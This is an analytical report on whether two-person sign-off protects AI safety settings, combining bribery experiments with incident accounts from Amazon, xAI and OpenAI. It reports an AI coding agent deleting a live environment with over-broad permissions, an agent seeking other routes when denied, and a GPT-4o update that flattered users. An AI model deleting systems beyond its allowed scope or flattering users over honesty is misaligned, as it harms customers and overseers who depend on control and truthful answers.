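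The power to block a deal had little effect because honest officials often gave in. When the two officials disagreed at first, the deal still went ahead in 73% of cases with full bribes and 53% with split bribes. If every honest official had held out, about 24% and 22% of deals would have succeeded, roughly the same as with one official. The messages help explain why so few held out. Of 132 statements, 56% argued for a strategy to earn more money, while only 12% mentioned the harm to others.

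### Why the experiments disagree

Later experiments produced mixed results. *Easier Together* (Verbel, 2024) reports that when Frank and colleagues (2015) had groups of three play both roles, the groups offered and accepted more bribes than individuals did. In *Do two bribe less than one?* (Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch, 2019), two bribers had to agree before they could pay an official. This rule had no effect in a single round but reduced bribery when people played repeatedly.

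Communication may explain some of the difference. Horten (2018), in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*, points out that people who had to agree could talk to each other in the two experiments where corruption rose, but not in the one where it fell. Horten then tested this with 177 participants, some of whom played officials who had 30 seconds to chat before deciding on a bribe.

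| Officials' decisions | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| Individual officials who accepted | 50% | 52% |
| Bribes that both accepted | 25% | 41% |
| Bribes that both rejected | 25% | 38% |

Without chat, the two officials in each pair seemed to choose independently. Chat hardly changed how often each official accepted a bribe, but it helped them make the same choice, and a corrupt deal needs both to accept. The evidence is weak because this was a student project that rewarded participants with snacks, but it shows how conversation could weaken a two-person rule without making anyone more dishonest.

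Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that requiring a second person's agreement reduced corruption because it made the outcome harder to predict. The benefit disappeared when a go-between knew the lowest bribe that an official would take. Someone who proposes a configuration change and knows exactly what a regular reviewer will accept has a similar advantage.

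How much a reward depends on the decision also seems to matter. In an experiment reported in *Bribery* (Gneezy, Saccardo and van Veldhuizen, 2016), two contestants could each bribe the referee who chose the winner. Bribes distorted the referee's judgement when the referee could keep only the winner's money, but not when the referee kept both bribes. By analogy, a safety reviewer's salary should do little harm, while a bonus that depends on this month's launch could do a lot. Company shares probably fall somewhere in between, since one approval rarely affects their value much.

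### Shared responsibility and the choice of partner

People may also find it easier to do something wrong when someone else takes part in the decision. Verbel compared two games with identical payoffs. In the bribery game, a citizen offered a bribe and an official accepted or refused it. In the embezzlement game, the official decided alone whether to take the money. In both games, a corrupt act gave the official and one other player 20 units each and took 40 from a third player. Officials were 9 percentage points more likely to act corruptly in the bribery game. Verbel attributes this to shared responsibility, although the experiment did not measure how responsible people felt.

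Code review also divides responsibility between two people, which can lead to social loafing. The bank Berg studied divided responsibility less evenly, because everyone knew who would take the blame for bad loans. An AI company could likewise state before a release which approver is responsible for which risk.

Two dishonest people still have to find and trust each other. Andrighetto, Angelovski and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Trust and trustworthiness in the villain's dilemma*, using a game in which partners could cheat the experimenter together but also cheat each other. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six. Some saw only their current partner's previous report of a die roll, with or without a label identifying the partner. Others saw the previous reports of everyone in the group, with labels.

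Participants who had the public information cooperated in cheating, while those with less information tended to betray each other and cooperated poorly. People who had been dishonest when playing alone were also less trustworthy partners in dishonesty. A two-person rule therefore has some protection against collusion, because a willing accomplice may be unreliable.

This is a problem for companies that keep open records of approvals. The records help investigators trace a harmful change, but they also let people who submit changes see which colleagues approve everything. Andrighetto and colleagues describe earlier research in which both honest and dishonest people tried to pair up with dishonest partners, because they profited from the partners' lies. A company can keep its records and still remove much of the opportunity to choose a lenient reviewer by having software pick one from a group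 of qualified people.

Collusion is common in the frauds that companies discover. Andrighetto and colleagues cite a 2020 report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners in which 51% of cases involved more than one person. This figure doesn't measure how often two-person rules fail, because it excludes the frauds they prevent. The rules also raise the share of cases involving collusion, since they force anyone who still wants to steal to recruit a partner.

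### How far bribery resembles pressure to ship

Participants in a bribery game know that a corrupt deal will hurt someone, while an engineer who weakens a filter to meet a deadline usually expects no harm or thinks the risk is small. The games also have few of the restraints found at work. Schikora's participants were anonymous, faced no punishment and earned about €14 on average, while an engineer could lose a job or a reputation. These differences suggest that deliberate wrongdoing should be less common in a company than in the laboratory.

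Other features of the games more closely resemble work in a product team. The two approvers know each other's views, expect to work together again and both benefit if the proposal goes ahead, while most of the possible harm falls on outsiders. A reviewer who blocks a colleague's change this week may need that colleague's approval next week. Groups in real companies sometimes put profit ahead of rules. Scientific American's *The Dark Side of Collaboration* describes how groups of engineers at Volkswagen faked emissions results for cars sold between 2008 and 2015. Neither this case nor the experiments show how often this happens.

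The experiments are therefore most relevant to shortcuts people take knowingly, such as approving a new system prompt when both people know the safety tests haven't finished. In those cases, a second approver from the same team, with the same deadline and bonus, may add little protection. Berg's results favour an approver whose pay doesn't depend on the launch and who will be held accountable for an incident. The Swiss bank results suggest that this person also needs evidence the author can't easily slant. No study has varied approvers' incentives while keeping everything else the same, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

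An approver's knowledge probably matters more than pay for catching honest mistakes, but incentives may still affect how carefully the approver checks. An approver who will have to explain an incident has a reason to open the test results, even when the person proposing the change seems trustworthy and the team is waiting.

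## Amazon: compulsory reviews after outages in 2025 and 2026

Between December 2025 and March 2026, Amazon twice responded to outages by making reviews compulsory. The December outage involved an AI agent's permissions, which are themselves a safety setting. The March outages affected ordinary retail software, so they are evidence about AI safety settings only by analogy.

### An agent with its operator's permissions

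In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud division, let an AI coding agent called Kiro make changes to a live system. According to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report blaming AI coding tools*, four people familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which caused a 13-hour outage. The outage affected Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in mainland China.

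In a post on 20 February 2026, Amazon blamed the outage on user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or by hand. It added that no customers had contacted it about the outage. Amazon also called the involvement of AI tools a "coincidence", according to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

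The two accounts are compatible, since the agent could delete the environment only because someone had given it too much access. Kiro normally needs approval from two people to release a change, according to Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake*, but in this case it had its operator's permissions, which were broader than intended. Amazon therefore already had a two-person rule, and a wrong setting apparently let the agent act without it.

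Amazon then introduced what it calls "mandatory peer review for production access", where production means the live systems that customers use. The phrase could mean that a colleague must approve each grant of access, and might then have noticed that the permissions were too broad. It could also mean that a colleague must approve each change made with that access, and so could have refused the deletion. Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, takes it to mean reviews of AI-generated changes. Either kind of review would help only if software enforced it, because the earlier two-person rule hadn't stopped Kiro.

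### Two retail outages in four days

On 2 March 2026, Amazon's shopping site began showing wrong delivery times at checkout. The fault led to about 1.6 million errors and 120,000 lost orders, according to NDTV, which cites a Business Insider report on internal Amazon documents. An outage on 5 March led to about 6.3 million lost orders. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that shoppers were locked out of checkout, account information and prices for six hours. An Amazon spokesperson said the problem was "related to a software code deployment", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

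The order figures are presumably estimates of what customers would otherwise have bought, and some of those customers probably placed their orders later. Even so, the 5 March outage accounts for about 98% of the total.

NDTV reports that, according to the internal documents, someone caused that outage by releasing a change without using Amazon's formal process for documenting and approving changes. Business Insider also described an internal finding that one authorised operator, acting alone, could make a far-reaching configuration change with no automatic check before it took effect.

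Amazon's public account partly supports this finding. In a second post, on 11 March, Amazon said only one of the recent incidents involved AI tools. An engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool drew from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems let the mistake "have broader impact than it should have". That incident was probably the 2 March outage, which NDTV says Amazon's AI assistant Q partly triggered.

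### What an approver could have caught

An approver and an automatic check would have helped with different parts of these failures. The table shows how each would most likely have helped, though Amazon has published too little about the changes to be sure.

| Outage | Reported cause | What an approver might have done | What automatic controls might have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | An agent with too much access deleted a live environment | Refused the access or the deletion | Blocked the deletion of live systems |
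| 2 March 2026 | An engineer probably followed advice from an outdated wiki | Noticed that the advice was out of date | Detected the wrong delivery times and stopped the release |
| 5 March 2026 | A change skipped documentation and approval | Asked what the change would affect | Rejected a faulty change or limited its reach |

Approval looks most useful in the December case, because a colleague needs little special knowledge to object to deleting a live environment. It looks less useful in the 2 March case, because a second engineer might have consulted the same wiki and been misled too.

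The 5 March case is harder to judge. Compulsory approval would have made someone explain the change to a colleague, but it is unclear from the reports whether a reviewer could have seen the fault. If not, two people could have approved the change and the outage would still have happened. Automatic validation could have stopped it, but only if someone had written a rule for that kind of error.

A staged rollout reduces the damage from faults that reviewers miss. If Amazon had first released the 5 March change to 1% of customers, it would have lost about 63,000 orders in the same six-hour failure instead of 6.3 million, assuming lost orders rise in proportion to the number of customers affected. Some changes to shared systems can't be confined to a small share of customers in this way.

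### The 90-day rule

On 10 March Amazon's retail technology teams discussed the outages at their weekly meeting. Dave Treadwell, the senior vice president in charge of Amazon's e-commerce systems, told staff about temporary practices that would add "controlled friction" to changes in the most important parts of the shopping site. According to NDTV, these practices formed a 90-day "code safety reset" covering about 335 "Tier-1" systems, meaning those that can directly affect customers.

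Engineers working on these systems had to get two people to review each change, record it in an internal documentation and approval tool, and use an automated system that applies Amazon's central reliability rules. Business Insider reported that senior managers would also audit changes. Treadwell promised longer-lasting safeguards, some based on fixed rules and others on AI agents.

The compulsory documentation and approval tool most directly addresses the 5 March outage. Making the process compulsory was a real change if teams could previously choose whether to use it. If it was already compulsory and someone ignored it, repeating the rule would achieve little unless software blocked unapproved changes.

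Quinn, who advises companies on their AWS bills, raised a related objection to the earlier peer-review rule, that it needed the people Amazon had been laying off. Amazon cut about 14,000 corporate jobs in October 2025 and 16,000 in January 2026, Roytburg reports, although most of the October cuts were middle managers. The reviewing time may have been manageable. If each of the 335 systems had ten changes a week and each reviewer spent 15 minutes on a change, the rule would have taken about 1,700 hours a week, or the working time of 42 people.

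Besides taking time, waiting for those reviewers may have led teams to release larger batches, which DORA warns can happen when approvals are added after a failure. A temporary rule also gives teams a reason to postpone awkward changes until it ends, which could delay some outages rather than prevent them.

### Senior approval and the part AI played

The Financial Times reported a further rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any change they had made with AI help, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Amazon denies this. It told Fortune that it had no such requirement (Rogelberg, 2026, *‘Proceed with caution’*), and in its 11 March post it calls reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools "false".

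Amazon's denial is consistent with the 90-day rule, because the two-reviewer requirement applied to critical systems whether or not an engineer had used AI. Treadwell may also have proposed senior approval that the company did not adopt. The public evidence is not enough to determine which account is right.

The dispute about AI's role is partly about what counts as AI involvement. An internal document prepared for the 10 March meeting originally listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a pattern of incidents going back to the third quarter of 2025. Someone deleted the reference before the meeting, according to the Financial Times, which saw both versions. CNBC reported that Treadwell told staff that best practices and safeguards for generative AI were not yet fully established. Amazon says none of the recent incidents involved AI-written code.

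The document covered several months, while Amazon's reply covers outages over about a week. Amazon's statement can also be accurate even though an AI tool contributed to an outage, because an engineer who follows bad advice from an AI tool hasn't released AI-written code. The deletion could have been meant to protect Amazon's image or to correct a claim that the evidence didn't support.

If only the 2 March outage involved AI, AI advice contributed to about 2% of the orders lost in the 2 March and 5 March outages. This figure excludes any orders lost in other severe incidents that week. The Financial Times counted four severe incidents in total. On Amazon's account, a rule requiring senior approval only for AI-assisted changes would not have covered the 5 March outage. A rule that selected changes for review by the systems they affect, as the 90-day rule did, would have covered it.

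### Did outages fall?

If the 90 days began with the meeting on 10 March, they ended around 8 June. Amazon does not appear to have said publicly whether the rule lapsed, was extended or was replaced. It also does not appear to have published outage figures from before and after the rule.

Public outage trackers can't supply the missing data. In November 2026, Outage.Report's *Is Amazon down?* listed no Amazon incident since October 2025, although Amazon had lost millions of orders in an outage during that time. On Black Friday, 27 November 2026, another tracker received 1,452 reports of problems with Amazon in an hour, compared with a usual 62, according to International Business Times' *Amazon Down On Black Friday?* (2026). Amazon had not given a cause that morning. Reports of the 5 March outage peaked at about 22,000, but on a different tracker, so the numbers don't show which outage was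 larger.

Even a clear fall in outages after March would be weak evidence that the reviews worked, because a more ordinary period tends to follow an unusually bad one (regression to the mean).

If a company averages two severe outages a month, occurring at random, about one month in seven will have four or more. Those bad months will average 4.5 outages, while the months after them will still average two. If managers introduce a new rule after each bad month, the rule will seem to cut outages by more than half even if it does nothing.

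Ninety days is also too short to reveal a modest benefit. This company would expect six outages in that time if the rule had no effect, and 4.5 if it prevented a quarter of them. The chance of four or fewer would be about 29% in the first case and 53% in the second, so a low count would be only weak evidence that the rule worked. Counting lost orders would be even less reliable, because one outage caused nearly all of the known losses in March and almost any later period would look better.

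How well this explains Amazon's case depends on whether March was bad luck. Quinn doubts that Amazon's outages were unusually frequent or severe, and says that "every large company has bad weeks", but Treadwell described a trend that began in the third quarter of 2025. If the underlying rate was rising, perhaps because AI tools had increased the number of changes, an unchanged number of outages after March could mean that the rule was working.

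Amazon also introduced several measures at once, so any fall in outages could be due to the two reviewers, the documentation, the automated checks, the audits or the corrected guidance for engineers. Teams may also have made fewer changes during the 90 days. Later changes complicate comparisons over longer periods. *Amazon rewrites its software engineering playbook* (Bishop, 2026) reports that by November 2026 Amazon had revised its role guidelines for software engineers to emphasise results for customers over how much AI the engineers use. That could affect how carefully they work, whatever the approval rules are.

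Amazon could have run a better test when the 90 days ended by dropping the second reviewer for a randomly chosen half of the 335 systems and keeping every other measure for all of them. Severe outages would probably have been too rare to compare, but the company could have compared the number of smaller failures and rolled-back changes per 1,000 releases.

### An Amazon security leader on repeated approval

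In June 2026, around the time the 90 days would have ended, Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, criticised having people approve AI agents' actions one by one. Brandwine told The Register that people asked to do this repeatedly start well, but "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job", according to The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*.

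Brandwine compared this approval fatigue to a new emergency room nurse who responds to every alarm but gradually stops after weeks of false ones. Safety researchers call the wider pattern normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing bad happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. The argument is plausible, but Brandwine gave no figures for how quickly approvers get worse or how many dangerous actions they miss.

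Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that Amazon also has a commercial reason to want fewer human checks. Amazon sells services for running AI agents, and those agents are less valuable if they must keep stopping for approval. Hembree adds that this doesn't make Brandwine wrong.

The criticism applies less to the 90-day rule. Someone supervising an agent may have to approve dozens of small actions in an hour, nearly all of them harmless. An engineer reviewing a release to a critical system makes fewer decisions, has more time for each and can look at test results. The difference could shrink if AI tools keep increasing the number of releases.

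Brandwine prefers what Amazon calls "accountability end to end". Each agent has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. That person remains responsible for any outage the agent causes, even if they did not approve each step. Amazon combines this with fixed bans on destructive actions, a limit on each agent's access and narrower permissions for each task.

One of Brandwine's examples closely resembles the December outage. An agent asked to upgrade a database may decide to delete and recreate it. If Amazon only denies it permission, the agent looks for another way to do the same thing. Brandwine said that explaining why the action would disrupt a live system gave "dramatically better results", but again provided no figures. Such an explanation is part of the agent's instructions, so removing it would be a safety change that someone might need to approve.

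Holding a person responsible may encourage more care when setting up an agent, as the threat of blame seems to have made the European bank's risk managers more careful. But a log identifies that person only after the damage is done. In the December case, a ban on deleting live environments could have stopped Kiro even though it had its operator's permissions, unless the same mistake in the access settings had also switched off the ban.

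## xAI: changes to Grok's instructions before and after a stricter review rule

Most of the incidents at xAI involved a model's instructions, so they are more relevant to AI safety settings than Amazon's retail outages are. xAI's chatbot Grok replies publicly to people on X, Elon Musk's social network. Between February and July 2025, changes to Grok's instructions led to biased or offensive replies three times. xAI promised stricter review after the second.

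### Two edits without approval

In February 2025 an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. X users soon found the instruction because xAI let them see Grok's system prompt. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said the company removed it once people pointed it out. He blamed a newcomer from OpenAI and said "the system is working as it should" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*), although that system relied on the public to find the fault after release.

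At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. One user who asked about a picture of a dog got a long reply about killings of white farmers, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). A New York Times reporter documented the pattern the same day.

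xAI said the next day that the edit was unauthorised and that someone had "circumvented" its existing review process for prompt changes. The company therefore had such a process by May, but it may not have had one in February. As VentureBeat points out, xAI did not explain how the edit got past it. The person may have ignored a written rule, or may have had privileges that overrode a technical block, as administrators do by default on GitHub. Software enforcement would fix the first problem, while the second calls for giving fewer people the power to override it.

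The edit may also have had effects its author did not intend. On 15 May Grok's output cast doubt on whether the Nazis had killed six million Jews. The Decoder suggests the edit may have been responsible, because it reportedly included an instruction to be sceptical of "mainstream narratives" in general. If the edit was responsible, a reviewer who tested the new prompt only with questions about South Africa would have missed one of its worst effects.

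### What xAI promised

xAI announced three measures. It would add checks to ensure that employees "can't modify the prompt without review". It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where anyone could comment on each change. And it would set up a team to watch for bad answers around the clock and respond to those that automated systems missed.

Only the first is mandatory sign-off. The word "can't" suggests that software would block unapproved edits, but xAI did not describe the new checks. Members of Congress from both parties asked what the checks were in a letter dated 21 July 2025 (Senator Hickenlooper's office, 2025). xAI does not appear to have answered publicly.

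### July 2025: two changes in two days

By the time of that letter, Grok had caused a worse incident. It began less than eight weeks after xAI's promise and followed two changes to Grok's instructions.

xAI made the first change openly. It added lines to the published prompt telling Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The New York Times dates this edit to 6 July, according to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, gives the date as 7 July.

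xAI made the second change at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, updating some of the code that supplies Grok's instructions. On 8 July Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". According to the letter from Congress, Grok repeated a trope popular with neo-Nazis more than 100 times in an hour.

xAI blamed the code update. It said the update had accidentally brought back old instructions, which were live for 16 hours, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Staff ran experiments, including removing parts of the instructions, to find out which lines were responsible. One line told Grok to "tell it like it is" without fear of offending people who are politically correct. Others told it to understand the tone of the post it was answering and to keep its reply engaging. Together they led Grok to echo extremist posts.

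Outsiders, including the software developer Simon Willison, at first suspected that the published "politically incorrect" line was the cause. After xAI's explanation, Willison (2025) pointed out that the line about telling it like it is had never appeared in the published prompts.

xAI's account is the more likely one. The company had tested the instructions, and it restored the "politically incorrect" line on 15 July after briefly withdrawing it, which would have been reckless if the tests had shown that line to be the cause. But xAI also had a reason to blame an accident rather than a deliberate edit, and outsiders couldn't repeat its tests on the live system. The two changes could also have reinforced each other, since both encouraged Grok to risk giving offence.

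The model may have been part of the problem. Willison cites an argument by Ian Bicking, another developer, that a prompt change could not make other companies' models behave this way. If Bicking is right, better training would have limited the damage from either change, whoever approved it.

### Had anyone approved the July changes?

The published edit was almost certainly intentional. In June, Musk had accused Grok of "parroting legacy media" and promised to fix it, and the new lines did what he had asked for. xAI has not published a record of who approved them.

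Less is known about the code update. Jewish Insider reports that in August 2025 Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, wrote to members of the House of Representatives that it was an "unintended update" and "a bug, plain and simple". Somebody presumably meant to release the update but did not foresee its effect. Lim said the bug departed from the company's "rigorous processes", but it is unclear from the published extracts of her letter whether a second person had approved the change.

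A reviewer may have read the code without noticing that it would reactivate old instructions, or there may have been no reviewer. xAI may also have treated the update as ordinary code, in which case a rule about prompt changes would not have covered it. A company could close that gap by requiring approval for any code that helps assemble the prompt. It could also use the hash check proposed in *Recursive Governance*, if the hash covered all the standing instructions that reach the model. Those instructions would no longer have matched the approved version on the night of 7 July, so the check would have suspended Grok before it posted anything.

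Monitoring was slow to end the incident. xAI said staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July. The incident had begun at 11 p.m. the night before and lasted 16 hours, until 3 p.m., so Grok stayed online for at least three hours after staff noticed. They could probably have ended the incident sooner by switching Grok off before looking for the cause.

### Publishing prompts as a check

Publishing Grok's prompt helped outsiders understand the July edit quickly. By the morning of 8 July, Lucas Hansen, a co-founder of the AI education non-profit CivAI, had linked the rightward shift in Grok's answers to specific new lines in the prompt.

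The New York Times later measured the effect of such edits by asking Grok the same 41 political questions under different versions of the prompt. When asked whether the left or the right had been more violent in the United States since 2016, Grok declined to answer without neutral statistics under the 16 May prompt. Under the one from July, it said the left had been associated with more violent incidents. By 11 July, the edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions. An approver could ask for the same comparison before release, which would reveal far more about an edit's effects than reading the new wording.

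Publishing Grok's instructions also lets outsiders see how xAI fixes problems. In July 2025, users found that the new Grok 4 model sometimes searched for Musk's opinions before giving its own. xAI added a line telling it to rely on independent analysis, and Willison could link to the exact edit.

But the public sees only what the company chooses to post. Willison found that xAI updated its GitHub page by hand, so the published prompt could differ from the one in use. He advised the company to automate the updates. Publishing prompts also doesn't reveal changes to training or other controls. In tests in April 2025, Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said its prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspected that xAI was also steering Grok by other means. Babuschkin replied "Good point" when someone asked for those other means to be made public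 too.

### Later incidents

In the most serious later incident, people were using Grok by January 2026 to make fake sexual images of real people. In August 2025, Grok's image generator was part of a separate app that made it harder to use photos of real people, according to Consumer Federation of America (2026), a consumer group. xAI later let Grok's account on X alter people's photos on request. Image generation and editing reached all users in December 2025, according to a lawsuit by the state of Virginia described in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026).

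Virginia and Oregon sued X and SpaceX in November 2026. Virginia's attorney general alleges that weak safeguards "were not a failure but a feature" (Barmann, 2026, *Two States File Lawsuits Against X and SpaceX Over Sexualized Images*). xAI, now a SpaceX subsidiary called SpaceXSI, says it tightened protections promptly when people misused the tool.

New Mexico sued in December 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *New Mexico Sues Musk and xAI Over Grok* (2026), the state alleges that employees, testers and users had repeatedly warned that Grok was prone to producing such images, but its press release does not date the warnings. If employees did warn the company before the release, another reader would have added little, because someone had already spotted the danger. The company lacked a person who had the authority to refuse and, like the European bank's risk managers, had no stake in the launch.

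Two faults in August 2026 have no known link to a configuration change. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes Grok's false accusations against Musk to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that a model reads. That explanation seems to have come from Grok, so it is weak evidence. The American Bazaar's *Grok users report nonsensical responses from the chatbot* (2026) attributes a period of meaningless replies to a technical glitch.

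xAI's (2026) safety framework, which took effect on 30 June, lists system prompts among its safeguards against misuse. It provides for named risk owners, monitoring of public comments on X and temporary shutdowns. Its sections on safeguards and incidents do not specify who must approve a change to a prompt.

### What an enforced rule could have stopped

A rule enforced by software would have helped with only some of these changes. The last column of the table is a judgement based on public information.

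| Change | Had anyone approved it? | Would enforced sign-off have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025: ignore certain critics | No | Probably, since xAI removed the line once people noticed it |
| May 2025: "white genocide" | No, someone bypassed review | Probably, unless the person could override the block |
| July 2025: "politically incorrect" line | Probably | No, because the company wanted it |
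| July 2025: old instructions reactivated | Unknown | Only if the rule covered the code and the reviewer saw what it would do |
| December 2025: photo editing for all users | Probably | Only if the approver was willing and able to block the launch |

Enforcement also has to apply to the most senior people. When the Pentagon announced in July 2025 that it had a contract to use Grok, a group of House Democrats asked whether Musk could "unilaterally access, modify, or influence" the government's version. A chief executive with that power can skip sign-off, and even without it may be able to tell the approver what to approve.

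Nobody appears to have reported another unauthorised prompt edit at xAI between May 2025 and early December 2026. This is mild evidence that the stricter rule worked. Two such edits, including the one in May, became public in Grok's first 18 months or so. At that rate, about two more would have come to light in the next 18 months, and the chance of seeing none would have been roughly one in seven. But a count that stops just after an incident tends to overstate the usual rate. Employees may also have become more careful after the bad publicity, with or without a technical block.

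The number of harmful edits that reviewers stopped is also unknown. The GitHub page shows only the edits that xAI released, so it would look the same whether reviewers had rejected ten dangerous edits or none. xAI has also disclosed little about its other checks. According to Fortune (2025), it released Grok 4 without the safety report that leading AI companies usually publish, and said it had carried out internal evaluations but gave no details. To let outsiders judge its sign-off rule, xAI would have to publish how many prompt changes employees proposed, how many changes reviewers refused or altered, and how many it later had to reverse.

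## OpenAI and Meta: harmful changes that passed review

Nobody outside xAI knows whether a second person approved the code update behind Grok's worst incident, but harmful changes at OpenAI and Meta are known to have passed review. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made ChatGPT flatter its users, after staff had tested it in several ways. In August 2025, Reuters revealed that Meta's written rules for its chatbots, which several departments had approved, allowed romantic conversations with children. Both cases are directly relevant to safety configuration because OpenAI had changed training settings and Meta had written a policy.

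### The checks before OpenAI's release

The update changed GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's default model at the time. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff test many small training changes separately, combine them into one model and then evaluate that model. The table gives the main checks in the order OpenAI lists them.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
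|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Long conversations with staff who know how OpenAI wants its models to behave | Some testers said the model felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly misuse by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | No failure reported |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |

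The safety evaluations could block a release. OpenAI also had tests for problems such as deception, but used them more to track progress than to stop a launch. Its published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy, the tendency to please users at the expense of honesty, but OpenAI had no release test for it.

The expert check came last, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), an investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. OpenAI first narrowed many candidate models to a handful with the best scores for intelligence and safety. In the A/B test, users preferred a version that staff called HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH only after that test. If that order is right, the experts objected to a model that the company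 already knew was popular.

### How training made the model too agreeable

In this stage of training, the model writes answers to a prompt and several reward signals score them. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings can be useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

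A small change in weighting can have a large effect. Suppose a user asks about a bad business plan, and the model can answer honestly or with flattery. The scores below are invented.

| Answer | Main signal | User ratings | Total if ratings count for 30% | Total if ratings count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

Training favours honesty at 30% and flattery at 40%. A reviewer could not tell this from the number alone, just as they could not judge the effect of a filter threshold from its value.

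The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have caused the problem. If each training change had required approval, all of them would therefore probably have passed. The system message may also have contributed. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) cites an OpenAI model designer who said the update launched with a system message that had unintended effects on behaviour.

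### The decision to launch

OpenAI says its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the tone team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the model's sycophancy before the launch. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal test results. An approver who read only those results would then not have known that the concern was specifically about sycophancy.

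OpenAI then chose to trust the good scores over a few experts' unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considers OpenAI's biggest mistake to be overriding the experts on the basis of automated tests and user ratings. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, but according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had not said who authorised its release.

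The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached all users the next day. By Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. ChatGPT had, for example, praised a user for stopping their medication, Georgetown Law reports. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday night, which reduced much of the harm, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty model for up to five days, when 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

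Releasing the model to a few users first did not prevent the incident, because the A/B test measured whether people liked the answers, and they liked the flattering ones. A staged rollout can catch only faults that affect what the company measures.

The rollback did not fully remove the sycophancy. OpenAI described the restored version as more balanced, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that it was also sycophantic. The company kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Chief executive Sam Altman had written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic. The restored version may have been better than HH but still worse than earlier models.

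### Has OpenAI held back later updates?

In May 2025 OpenAI promised to approve model behaviour explicitly before every launch. Problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the A/B results looked good. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy, give more weight to expert spot checks, add an optional trial phase for some updates and publish fuller release notes. It did not say which person or team could refuse a launch.

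OpenAI did add the tests, and its *GPT-5 System Card*, published with the new model in August 2025, reports a sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paid users, according to the extract in *GPT-5s Are Alive*. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* added further tests that October, including one for emotional reliance on the model. These figures suggest that measuring sycophancy helped OpenAI reduce it, though GPT-5 also differed from GPT-4o in many other ways.

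No public report appears to describe an update that OpenAI held back under the May 2025 rules. The closest case is "adult mode", a plan to allow erotic conversations in ChatGPT. Altman announced it in October 2025, and OpenAI delayed it twice before shelving it indefinitely in March 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). None of the coverage links the decision to the May 2025 rules.

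The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* reports that OpenAI's council of outside advisers on well-being had unanimously opposed ChatGPT's planned adult mode. NDTV's *OpenAI delays ChatGPT adult mode amid concerns over suicide cases* reports that members raised their concerns with the company in January. The software meant to keep children out mistook minors for adults in about 12% of cases. ChatGPT had about 100 million underage users a week, so at that error rate about 12 million would have got through.

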